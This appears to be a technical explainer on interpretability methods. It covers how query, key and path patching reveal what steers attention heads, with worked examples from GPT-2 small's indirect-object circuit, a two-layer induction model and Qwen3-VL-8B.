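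Geva and colleagues came closer with a second measurement. They checked whether the combined output of a layer's attention heads at the last position pointed most strongly to the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the queries. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the share to 30.2 percent, as expected if the heads extract the answer from the subject. Blocking attention to everything except the subject lowered it almost as far, to 31.5 percent.

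That second drop is informative because the last position could still attend to the subject, whose keys and values had not changed. The drop is consistent with the idea that the last position needs the relation to form a query that retrieves the right fact. But the cut also removed any information the heads had been copying from the other words, and it increased their weights on the subject. These effects can't be separated using the heads' outputs alone. Comparing each head's relative scores across the subject tokens before and after the cut would have shown directly whether the query had changed.

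If knocking out the edge from END to S2 clearly shifts a later head's attention pattern, we still don't know which of the lost information caused the shift. The edge can carry several things at once, such as the name "John", its position in the sentence, and the fact that it occurred before, and a knockout removes them all. To separate them, an experimenter has to leave the edge in place and change only what a chosen component contributes to the later head's query.

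## How does patching only a query or a key identify what steers a head?

A query patch or key patch replaces a head's whole query or key vector with its counterpart from a source prompt, leaving every attention edge open. It shows whether the information that determines where the head attends is in the query or in the keys. Path patching replaces only one earlier component's contribution to that vector, so it shows which component supplied the information.

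### Replacing the whole vector

Patching the query of a head at END in the Mary and John sentence makes the head compute new scores and weights from the source prompt's query and the base prompt's keys. Its values are unchanged, so any change in its output comes from a change in where it attends. A key patch instead replaces the keys at chosen positions and leaves the query and values unchanged.

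Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed a task in which patching the query and patching the keys should lead to different answers. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, a strip of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The base and source runs differed in both the image and the question. Suppose the base question asks about the star and the source question asks about the heart. If the query encodes the request, patching it should make the model give the letter inside the heart in the base image. If the keys encode the layout, patching them should direct the model's attention to the star's position in the source image, so that it gives the letter at that position in the base image.

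Both predictions held in most cases. Patching the queries of eight selected heads at the word "star" produced the predicted letter in 81.0 percent of held-out cases. Giving eight selected heads the source image's keys did so in 83.1 percent. Patching both queries and keys in ten heads made the model choose the same panel as in the source run in 95.0 percent of cases. The same patches in random heads almost never worked.

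The query patch also made the model answer with the letter at the source run's location in 8.1 percent of cases, as if it had received the result of the search as well as the request. Gandikota and colleagues explain that the model forms this result while these heads run, so some of the heads' queries already contain part of it. A whole query combines everything that earlier components have written for the head to use, so replacing it transfers all of that.

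### How the weights respond

Because the softmax responds only to differences between scores, the log-odds between two positions j and l are

log(weight(j) / weight(l)) = q · (kⱼ − kₗ) / √d

If a patch changes the query by dq, the log-odds shift by

dq · (kⱼ − kₗ) / √d

Only the part of dq, the change in the query, that lies along the difference between the two keys affects the balance of attention between "Mary" and "John". Even a large change in the query leaves that balance the same if it is perpendicular to the difference.

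If a patch changes the keys by dkⱼ and dkₗ instead, the shift is

q · (dkⱼ − dkₗ) / √d

Changing both sides produces both shifts and an interaction term:

dq · (dkⱼ − dkₗ) / √d

An example with two-entry vectors shows how large this term can be, leaving out the division by √d. In the base prompt, the query is (2, 0), the key at "Mary" is (1, 0), and the key at "John" is (0, 1). In the source prompt, the two entries of every vector are swapped.

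| Run | Query | Key at "Mary" | Key at "John" | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Query patch | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Key patch | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Both patches | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |

Either patch alone reverses the weights, and applying both restores them. The log-odds start at 2. The query patch subtracts 4, the key patch subtracts 4, and their interaction adds 8, which returns the log-odds to 2. Adding the effects of the two separate patches would give log-odds of −6 and a weight of about 0.002 on "Mary", but the true weight with both patches is 0.88.

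The source run also has exactly the same attention pattern as the base run, so comparing the two patterns would suggest that nothing relevant differs between the prompts. But the query and keys match through a different code in each run, so either patch alone breaks the match.

Conversely, patching the query or the keys alone can leave attention unchanged even when patching both shifts it. Suppose the base query and both base keys are (1, 0), so the head attends equally to the two names. The source query is (1, 2), and the source keys are (1, 1) at "Mary" and (1, 0) at "John". Either patch alone gives both names a score of 1. Patching both gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 1, with attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. An experimenter who tried only the separate patches would wrongly conclude that neither the query nor the keys matter. A query patch measures only the new query's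 effect with the base prompt's keys, so a full test patches each side alone and then both together.

The interaction has no natural split between query and key. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how injecting a concept into a model's activations changes where certain heads attend. It splits the change in each score into a query term, which uses the original keys, and a key term, which uses the altered query, so the interaction counts towards the key term. For the table above, this convention would give −4 for the query and +4 for the keys, although patching the keys alone gives −4. Over the full context, removing either term changed the attention distribution by a broadly similar amount, with ratios of query effect to key effect between 0.63 and 1.63. Those ratios might have been different if the interaction had been counted in the query term.

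### Isolating one sender in four passes

Knowing that the query matters doesn't tell us which component wrote the relevant part of it. Gandikota and colleagues found that patching the output of the model's first MLP at the shape word made the model answer the source question in 98.3 percent of cases. This shows that the MLP supplies the request, but it doesn't show that the MLP acts through the queries of those eight heads, because an ordinary activation patch changes the input to every later component that reads from that position.

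Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to close this gap. The sender is the earlier head under suspicion, and the receiver is the input where its changed output may arrive. In the running example, the receiver could be the query of a head at END that copies names, and the sender an earlier head that also writes at END. The source prompt could be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to". The method takes four passes through the model:

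1. Run the source prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run the base prompt and record every head's output.
3. Run the base prompt again, giving the sender its output from the source prompt. Hold every other head at its output from the base prompt, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the query that the receiving head computes under these conditions.
4. Run the base prompt once more with nothing held fixed, and replace only the receiving head's query with the saved one.

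The third pass produces the query that the receiving head would have had if the sender alone had behaved as it did on the source prompt. This pass can't show the query's effect, because the receiving head's output is held fixed along with the others. The fourth pass shows that effect in isolation, because the sender is back to its normal output and the altered query is the only thing patched.

Wang and colleagues compared the logit difference in the fourth pass with the unmodified model's, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. An experimenter can also examine the receiving head's attention pattern in that pass. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure for keys and values, and for several receivers at once.

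The log-odds formula links this test to a whole query patch. If no MLP responds to the change and the normalisation divides by the same factor c as before, then the change in the query is

dq = W_Q · (sender's source output − sender's base output) / c

Suppose the base query (2, 0) in the table is the sum of (1.5, 0) from one head and (0.5, 0) from another. Their source versions are (0, 1.5) and (0, 0.5). Path patching the larger contribution changes the query to (0.5, 1.5), which lowers the log-odds from 2 to −1 and the weight on "Mary" from 0.88 to 0.27. Path patching only the smaller one changes the query to (1.5, 0.5), which lowers the log-odds to 1 and the weight to 0.73. The log-odds shifts of −3 and −1 add up to the −4 from patching the whole query, so the head with the larger contribution accounts for three quarters of the total shift.

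In a real model the parts don't add up so exactly. Patching one sender can change the length of the residual vector, and normalisation then rescales every other component's contribution to the query. An MLP may also respond to one sender only when another is present.

### Which routes count

In the third pass, the sender can affect the receiver directly through the residual stream or through the MLPs in between. It cannot affect the receiver through other attention heads, because their outputs stay fixed at the recorded values. Without this restriction, an intermediate head could respond to the changed sender and alter the query, and the experimenter would attribute that head's effect to the sender.

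The fourth pass excludes any effect the sender has by writing directly towards the answer or by changing the receiving head's values. But the model recomputes everything after the altered query, so the change in the logit difference includes how all later components respond to it.

These restrictions also mean that the sender has to write at the receiver's position, because the third pass blocks every intermediate head that could carry its signal there from elsewhere. For the query at END, the test can only pick out earlier heads that write at END. It misses a head that detects at S2 that "John" has occurred before, even if the query ultimately depends on that head. Path patching into the query identifies the head that moved the information to END. To trace the information further back, the experimenter makes that head the receiver and tests what affects its values at S2. Wang and colleagues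 worked backwards from the answer in this way.

The same rule applies to a key patch, but at the key's position. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant key is at "Sally", so a sender that steers the later head through this key must write there. Wang and colleagues used a test of this kind to find earlier heads that act through keys.

Whether the MLPs recompute affects what counts as a direct effect. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe a general version of the third pass that restores every component after the sender, except the receiver, to its base value. In their experiments on GPT-2 medium, they followed Wang and colleagues and let the MLPs recompute. If the MLPs are also held fixed, only the direct path from sender to receiver remains, and a sender that influences the receiver only through an MLP will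 seem to have no effect. If the MLPs recompute, the sender's measured effect includes signals that an MLP may have substantially transformed. Running both versions would show how much of the effect passes through MLPs.

### Testing a whole explanation

Path patching one head at a time produces a list of influential senders, but it doesn't show whether the list is enough to explain the receiving head. To test this, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They treat the network as if each path had its own copy of the input. They then feed the original text to the paths that are important according to an explanation, and a different text to all the others. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should barely change.

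They applied this to the induction mechanism in a two-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. In the simplest account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what a previous-token head wrote, and its value only on the token it copies. On their scale, 100 percent means the prediction loss stays the same on every example, and zero means the account does no better than the claim that the induction heads are irrelevant. The query account alone scored 48.7 percent and the key account alone scored 53.3 percent. The full account, which includes the value, scored only 28.2 percent.

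The failed tests had left out paths through some first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the current token. Adding those paths raised the query's score to 72.6 percent. A similar change to the key, which limited it to what the first layer's heads read from the single preceding token, scored only 55.8 percent, which suggested that the key also used earlier tokens. Allowing both the query and the key a window of three tokens raised their joint score from 52.5 to 59.5 percent. One of the two induction heads also seemed to attend to words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. With extra paths into that head's key, the full account, including the value, reached 73.5 percent.

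So even in a very small model, the textbook senders accounted for only part of what the query and key inputs did. Even a high score would have shown only that the chosen paths were sufficient on the tested texts, not that the list was complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a vote among identical components, where any majority reproduces the outcome. A set of paths can therefore score perfectly while leaving out others that contribute in the same way.

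### Normalisation and rotary position encoding

The formulas above apply to the query and key that enter the dot product. In many recent models, these differ from the vectors that W_Q and W_K produce. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) describes a model that first normalises each head's query and key to a standard size, then applies rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries by an angle that grows with the token's position. Because the model rotates queries and keys by the same rule, their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) describes this as using a different bilinear form, in effect a different QK matrix, at each distance.

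Rotation can distort the result of a patch if the two prompts don't line up. Suppose the source prompt has a few extra words, and the difference in position equals a quarter turn in one pair of entries. A query saved after rotation is then a quarter turn away from the one it replaces, even if both had the same content. In the earlier example, this would turn (2, 0) into (0, 2) and move most of the attention from "Mary" to "John". The experimenter might mistake the effect of the shift in position for a difference in meaning.

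Gandikota and colleagues saved their queries after normalisation and rotation. This was safe because their two prompts matched token by token, so the rotation was the same in both. With prompts of different lengths, an experimenter can save the query before rotation and let the model rotate it for its new position.

Normalisation matters more when the experimenter changes only one sender's contribution than when they patch the whole query, because a whole source query comes out the same whether the model normalises it before or after the swap. In GPT-2, which doesn't normalise its queries, a sender that doubles the length of a query doubles all its log-odds. A model that normalises its queries cancels nearly all of that change, so an experimenter who adds the sender's contribution after normalisation would record an effect that the model would have removed. Path patching avoids this error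 as long as the third pass recomputes the normalisation.

### Keys that several heads share

Many recent models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the model that Gandikota and colleagues studied, four query heads share each set. Overwriting the stored keys would therefore change where all four heads attend, and an effect on the answer could come from any of them. *MetaSteer* (2026), which trains small changes to a model's attention matrices, notes that a single key-side change disturbs every head in the group, each through its own query. For a similar reason, *Weight Patching* (2026), which swaps parameters between models, does not replace the shared key and value matrices when it replaces a single head.

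One head can still be tested alone by changing activations. Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the chosen head's scores from its own query and the source image's keys, and left the stored keys unchanged for the other three heads. The TransformerLens library can make this easier because it creates a separate copy of the key and value matrices for each query head, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) explains.

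When four heads share keys, patching the keys for only one head shows how that head uses them. It doesn't show an earlier component's full effect on the model, because a component that writes into a shared key affects all four heads. To measure that effect, the experimenter has to let the component's change reach every head that shares the keys.

### Where the head looks and what it copies

Replacing the keys and values at a position together mixes a change in where the head looks with a change in what it copies. Let w be the head's weight on one position, v what it would write from that position alone, and r the weighted average of what it would write from the rest. Its output is w·v + (1 − w)·r. If new keys change the weight to w′ and new values change the content to v′, the output changes by

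(w′ − w)(v − r) + w(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)(v′ − v)

The first term comes from the head attending to the position more or less than before, the second from the head copying different content, and the third from both changes together. A joint patch gives only the sum of the three terms.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used a joint patch of this kind on small transformers they had trained to extract digits. The models receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must return the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For 255 in base 16 at position 0, the answer is 15. The models got 99.83 percent of new combinations of N, B and D right. Linear readouts could recover N/B^D, an intermediate step of the textbook formula, from the token that holds D, so it was plausible that the output positions read this result from there.

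In every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the D token with those from another prompt. The queries still came from the base prompt. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone had the same effect in only 67.63 percent of cases. So the output positions use these keys and values to obtain D, not an intermediate result that depends on N and B.

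That is strong evidence about what the route carries, which the experiment was designed to test, but it doesn't show whether D affects where the output positions attend. They may always attend to the D token and copy a different value from it when D changes, or changing D may change the key and therefore how much they attend to that token. Copying is the more natural guess because the D token always holds the requested position in these prompts, but only patching the keys and values separately could settle it. Patching had no effect for N or B, so neither the keys nor the values carried anything about N or B that changed the answer, unless their effects happened to cancel on every example.

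Gandikota and colleagues tested the values separately from the queries and keys in the ten heads from their joint patch. Patching only the source image's values into these heads left the answer unchanged in 96.8 percent of cases, while patching only the queries and keys redirected the model in 95.0 percent. For these heads, the two runs therefore differed in how queries matched keys rather than in the content they copied. Patching all three together redirected the model in only 82.6 percent of cases, so the joint patch understated the effect of the queries and keys.

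After patching a whole upstream layer, an experimenter may want to know how much of the effect came from changes in where later heads look. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which studies how persuasive text changes a model's choice among listed options, tests this by transferring attention patterns. One test takes the patterns that selected heads had after the upstream patch and imposes them on an otherwise untouched run. If the answer still changes, the shift in attention is enough to produce the change. Another test repeats the upstream patch but holds those heads at their original patterns, so any remaining effect must have come by another route. The patterns of the main group of heads accounted for a substantial part of the upstream effect. But an attention pattern depends on both queries and keys, so transferring it doesn't show which of the two changed.

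## Which components steer attention in GPT-2 small?

Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the indirect-object task backwards through GPT-2 small. They looked first for the heads that write the answer, then for the heads that steer those heads' attention, and so on towards the start of the network. Their account covers 26 of the 144 heads. It is an early result on a small model, but it applies query and key tests at several steps of a single computation.

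The table lists the relevant heads. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. S1+1 is the token after the first "John", which is "went" in the running example.

| Heads | Write at | Attend to | Act through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads: 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Keys of the Induction Heads |
| Duplicate Token Heads: 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Values of the S-Inhibition Heads |
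| Induction Heads: 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Values of the S-Inhibition Heads |
| "Fuzzy" versions of these two types: 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | S1 or S1+1, less sharply | Keys of the S-Inhibition Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Queries of the Name Mover Heads |
| Name Mover Heads: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | The answer |

According to this account, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. The S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to END, where it enters the Name Movers' queries and turns their attention away from "John". The Name Movers then copy "Mary".

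### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues began by path patching from each head at END directly to the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. On average, these heads had an attention weight of 0.59 on IO.

To find out what the heads do with a name, the researchers took the vector at each name after the first MLP, passed it through a head's OV circuit and converted the result to logits. For all three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 percent of samples, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. These heads would copy "John" just as reliably as "Mary" if they attended to it, so the remaining question is why they attend to "Mary".

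Attribution with frozen attention patterns would have found much the same three heads, because a head's direct contribution to the logits doesn't pass through any later attention pattern. It would also have traced their output back to "Mary", but the two approaches diverge one step further back.

### What directs the Name Movers

Wang and colleagues set aside the Name Movers' values because the copying test had already accounted for them, and set aside the keys on an assumption discussed below. They then patched the path from each earlier head into the Name Movers' queries at END. Patching significantly reduced the logit difference for four of these heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

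They also patched all four heads together and found that the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. The source prompts contained three different names, so the patch removed from the Name Movers' query whatever the four heads write when a name occurs twice. The keys at "Mary" and "John" did not change, so the shift in attention came from the query. This is the study's most direct evidence about targeting, because the experiment measured the attention pattern as well as the answer.

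Wang and colleagues called the four senders S-Inhibition Heads because they reduce attention to the subject. The heads attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, and pass on both the name there and the position of its earlier occurrence. To measure how much the task depends on these heads, the researchers removed them from the 26-head circuit, with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. This left a logit difference of only 0.24, compared with 3.56 in the full model. That figure reflects everything the heads do, not only their effect on the Name Movers' queries.

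If the attention patterns had been frozen, the query patch would have had no effect. The S-Inhibition Heads write at END, while the Name Movers copy from "Mary", so the S-Inhibition Heads can't affect the Name Movers through the values either. A graph made with frozen patterns would show "Mary" passing through the Name Movers to the answer. It would show any effects the S-Inhibition Heads have by other routes, but not their role in making the Name Movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

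*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) later found related information in the same places using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a small number of active features. Some features in the Name Movers' queries, and in the S-Inhibition Heads' values and outputs, indicated the position of the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had described the signal as the position of the first "John", but with only two candidate names, the position of one determines the position of the other. Finding these features shows that the query contains the information, but it took path patching to show that the model uses it.

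A list of senders applies only to the receivers tested. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues studied head 19.1, which attends to the subject and lowers its logit. Patching paths into its query identified heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 as senders, a mostly different set from the senders to the other mover heads. Two heads can therefore read from the same position and contribute to the same task while different sets of heads steer their attention.

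### What directs the S-Inhibition Heads

The next step was to find what the S-Inhibition Heads depend on, and their values mattered most. Four heads that write at S2 had a significant effect through those values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to S1+1.

This result concerns what the S-Inhibition Heads copy, not where they attend. What they copy becomes part of the Name Movers' query, so the content that one head moves determines where another head attends. Frozen attribution could trace the path from the second "John" into the S-Inhibition Heads, but the trace would stop at the Name Movers' query and would not connect to the choice of "Mary".

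Different heads, 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10, were the helpful senders to the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads at S2. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but spreads some weight over the tokens in between. Head 5.8 puts its largest weight on the first token of the prompt and its second largest, less than 0.1, on S1+1. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and also to tokens before the subject. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that these heads amplify the position signal from the other heads at S2.

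A key can change a head's output only by changing its attention pattern, so these three senders must affect where the S-Inhibition Heads attend. Presumably they increase attention from END to S2. But the published result gives only the change in the logit difference, so the shift in the attention pattern is an inference.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also acted through these keys, but in the opposite direction. Their output helps the answer through the S-Inhibition Heads' values but hurts it through those heads' keys. A frozen graph would include only the first effect, while ablating a whole head would mix the two.

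The researchers found no significant direct effect from any earlier head on the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads, but their test could have missed one. Base and source prompts share a template, so the END token is "to" in both and the text before it has the same grammar. If the query amounts to "find a repeated name" in every such sentence, it is nearly the same in both runs, and patching can't detect what produces it. Testing one sender at a time can also miss a signal that several heads supply redundantly.

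The search also considered only attention heads as senders. MLPs could contribute to the query too, and they matter to the task as a whole, since removing all of them after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads.

They used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model predicts "Mary" by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" too should cause more errors. They put a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of sentences in which "John" had the higher logit rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. In control sentences where the extra occurrence was "John" instead, that share was 0.4 percent.

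In the confusing sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. One would expect this if the key at a repeated name draws their attention, but nobody patched the keys in these sentences to check. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have come up with such examples without knowing the circuit.

### Previous-token heads that act through keys

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the induction pattern from the Aunt Sally example, so the representation at "went" should include the information that the previous word was "John", which these heads read through their keys.

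To find where the Induction Heads' keys at S1+1 get their information, Wang and colleagues patched paths into those keys. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 stood out, and both attend mainly to the preceding token. Outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, these two heads also gave more weight to the preceding token than any other head in the model. On the same sequences, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

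A frozen graph could be misleading at this step. The Previous Token Heads write at "went", and the Induction Heads read both a key and a value from that position. The graph may therefore contain an edge from 4.11 to an Induction Head, but the edge would measure only what the Induction Head copies. It would omit that the information written at "went" is what makes the Induction Head attend there. The omission is easier to notice for the Name Movers, because no such value route exists in their case.

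Wang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on the Induction Heads' queries at S2 and found no significant effect, although earlier research had described a second form of induction in GPT-2 that works through the query. The result fits the simpler account, in which the token "John" supplies the query itself, without a contribution from earlier heads. The second form may still occur on other texts.

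The key-side route also appears in the model's weights. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026), who did not work on the indirect-object study, calculated how closely the directions each component writes to match the directions each later component reads from. The calculation used no prompts and did not target a particular behaviour, yet the strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits. The map shows which connections the weights permit, but patching is needed to test whether the model uses a given connection on the sentence about Mary and John.

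The number of senders on such a list depends on the minimum effect size for inclusion. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that discards connections whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. At a low threshold, the search recovered the Previous Token Heads in GPT-2 small, along with many heads that the original study does not mention.

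### The untested keys at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues did not patch the Name Movers' keys, reasoning that "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little task-specific information. This reasoning holds for information about which name is repeated, because neither "Mary" nor the first "John" can attend to later tokens. But the keys could still help explain why the Name Movers attend to names rather than to "store" or "drink".

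Their source prompts would probably not have revealed this anyway, because they replace every name in the base prompt with another name. If the key at "Mary" mainly indicates that the token is a name, patching it with the key at "Anna" changes very little.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, later examined these keys with a different method. They split a head's QK matrix into 64 parts, each pairing one direction in the query-side vector with one in the key-side vector. The attention score is the sum of 64 terms, one from each part. For each pair of tokens, they kept the large positive terms and dropped the largest group whose sum was zero or less. This usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. They then measured how much each earlier head had written along the remaining directions at the query and key positions.

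On 256 indirect-object sentences, the important contributions to the key side at IO came from very early layers. For head 9.9, the strength of the key-side signal cleanly separated names from other words. This suggests that Wang and colleagues were right to expect little task-specific information on the key side, but that the keys still matter because they help make names possible targets. Since "John" is also a name, that signal can't explain why the head attends more to "Mary". The query is the better explanation.

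Franco and Crovella also tested the connections by removing an earlier head's contribution along the selected directions, only at the input of the later head. For head 10.0 at IO, this lowered the attention score and generally lowered the logit difference in proportion. The edits were small. The vectors before and after typically had a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. As they describe it, the edit changes the head's input at "Mary", which may affect its value as well as its key, so the drop in the attention score is better evidence about the key than the drop in the logit difference.

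At END, their method picked out 8.6 as a major contributor to both 9.9 and 10.0, and for 9.9 it also highlighted 7.3 and 7.9. This agrees with path patching, even though their method used no source prompts. The method follows only positive contributions to the score of the token a head attends to. If that token is "Mary", then 8.6 raises its score, and so may do more than lower the score for "John", which is all the name S-Inhibition suggests. The attention weights alone could not show this, because either change would shift them in the same direction.

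Head 9.6 behaved differently. Removing the contributions to its query lowered its attention score, as expected, but raised the logit difference. The effect reversed when the researchers removed the same signal at the sender's output, where other heads could also lose it. They suggest that 9.6 plays a different role from the other two Name Movers. The edit may instead have lowered the score for "John" more than the score for "Mary", which would increase the attention weight on "Mary". The score for a single token isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

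The trace leaves out MLPs and covers only heads that put more than half their weight on one token other than the first. It also ignores negative contributions, which Franco and Crovella found to be important when a head does not attend to a token. If the S-Inhibition Heads work partly by lowering the score for "John", the trace would not detect it.

### How much of induction does the standard account explain?

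Wang and colleagues replaced one suspected sender at a time and checked for damage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the induction mechanism in their two-layer model by replacing everything except the suspected paths and checking whether the predictions were preserved.

The model has eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 is the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads. In the initial account, the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their keys only from head 0.0, and their values only from the attended token.

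To test the claim about the query, the researchers kept the direct path from the current token and fed every other path into the query from an unrelated text. They compared the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, before and after. They repeated this on 100,000 passages of 300 tokens each and scored the claim as

score = 1 − (average change in loss under the claim) / (average change in loss under the baseline)

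The averages use the size of each change, so increases and decreases can't cancel. The baseline replaces all the paths through both induction heads. A score of 48.7 percent for the query therefore means that the test still caused about half as much disturbance as replacing those paths entirely. These are the scores in percent, with each row adding paths to the one before, except that the second row also limits the key to the single preceding token:

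| Paths in the account | Value | Query | Key | Query and key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claims | 64.1 | 48.7 | 53.3 | – | 28.2 |
| Plus first-layer heads reading the relevant token | 86.2 | 72.6 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 48.6 |
| Plus a window of three tokens for query and key | – | – | – | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| Plus the attended token's own paths into the key of 1.5 | – | – | – | – | 73.5 |

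The combined scores are lower than the separate ones because each separate test disturbs only the inputs it covers, while the full test disturbs all three. The value was the easiest part to repair. Adding the first-layer heads raised its score to 86.2 percent, while the key's score barely improved. In this model, the standard account explained what the induction heads copy better than where they attend.

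Freezing the attention patterns would have hidden this difference. If the pattern stays at its recorded value, replacing the query and key inputs changes nothing, so any claim about those inputs would score 100 percent, including the claim that they depend on nothing. Against the same baseline, the initial account as a whole would score 64.1 percent instead of 28.2 percent, the same as its value part scores alone.

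The researchers added the last row of the table after examining individual tokens where the account failed. The patched model had more trouble predicting words such as "Newport" and the "Bat" of "Batiste" when they had already appeared in the passage. The researchers therefore proposed that head 1.5 also attends to words that tend to recur. To do this, the head needs information about a token's identity in that token's own key, and the earlier accounts had cut the path that carries it.

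Before adding the route, they checked the proposal on two subsets of tokens. On tokens where induction helps the prediction, the average change in loss was 0.219 under the account with the three-token window, against a baseline of 0.907. On less common words that had already occurred in the passage, it was 0.777 against 1.444. The account therefore left about a quarter of the effect unexplained in the first subset and more than half in the second, which fits the idea that two mechanisms determine where the same head attends.

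## What have query and key patches shown in larger and newer models?

In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads copy information to END, where it directs the Name Mover Heads' attention through their queries. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language part has 1,152 attention heads, eight times as many as GPT-2 small. Some heads locate the part of an image that holds the answer. Others copy that location to the token position where the model answers, and it directs the attention of the heads that read the image.

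### A different letter for each explanation

The patches on strips of shapes and letters are easy to interpret because each kind of transferred information leads to a different answer. Suppose the two runs look like this:

| Run | Question asks about | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | star | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, E |
| Source | heart | circle, F | square, G | star, H | heart, K |

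Without a patch, the base run gives A. A patch that transfers only the request for a heart should give B, and one that transfers only the source's layout, with its star in panel 3, should give C. A patch that transfers the result of the search, "panel 4", should give E, and one that copies the source's answer should give K.

Gandikota and colleagues kept only pairs in which these five letters differed and the model answered both questions correctly.

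They chose the heads on separate data from the final test. On 200 pairs, they patched each head alone and ranked the heads by their effect. On another 100 pairs, they decided how many of the top heads to patch together, usually the smallest number that produced the predicted letter at least 80 percent of the time. These are the results on 500 further pairs:

| Patch at the name of the shape | What it should transfer | Letter in the example | Cases with the predicted letter |
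|---|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Request | B | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | Layout | C | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of 10 heads | Location of the answer | E | 95.0% |
| Outputs of 16 heads | Location of the answer | E | 85.9% |
| Image values read by the same 16 heads | Nothing that changes the answer | A | 95.4% |

Patching random heads from the same layers changed the answer in at most 0.1 percent of cases. Gandikota and colleagues call the 16 heads binding heads. These heads pass on where the answer is, not which letter is there.

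To find queries that carry the request without the location, the researchers re-ranked the heads by how much each one moved the request minus how much it moved the location. The patch then needed 128 heads to reach the 80 percent threshold, but it transferred the request in 94.5 percent of cases and the location in none. The choice of heads therefore affects what a query patch tests, even when every patch replaces the same kind of vector.

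The original heads also worked on other requests. When the strips contained coloured circles and the question named a colour, the query patch succeeded in 98.9 percent of cases and the key patch in 99.8 percent. When the question named both a colour and a shape, as in "the red star", patching the queries at the colour word changed only the requested colour in 78.6 percent of cases, and patching them at the shape word changed only the requested shape in 85.9 percent.

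### From a copied location to a query

The binding heads act at the name of the shape, but the model has to answer at the colon in "Answer:". Sixteen relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the location there. Patching the values they read moved the answer to the source's panel in 87.5 percent of cases. Patching their queries left the answer unchanged in 86.9 percent of cases, and patching their keys did so in 99.2 percent. This suggests that these heads affect the answer mainly through what they copy rather than where they look.

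The copied location then guides where other heads attend. Patching the queries of 32 gaze heads at the colon moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0 percent of cases, while patching random heads never did. Giving the gaze heads the source image's keys left the answer unchanged in 93.2 percent of cases. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these keys match the query by location, and the locations are the same in both images.

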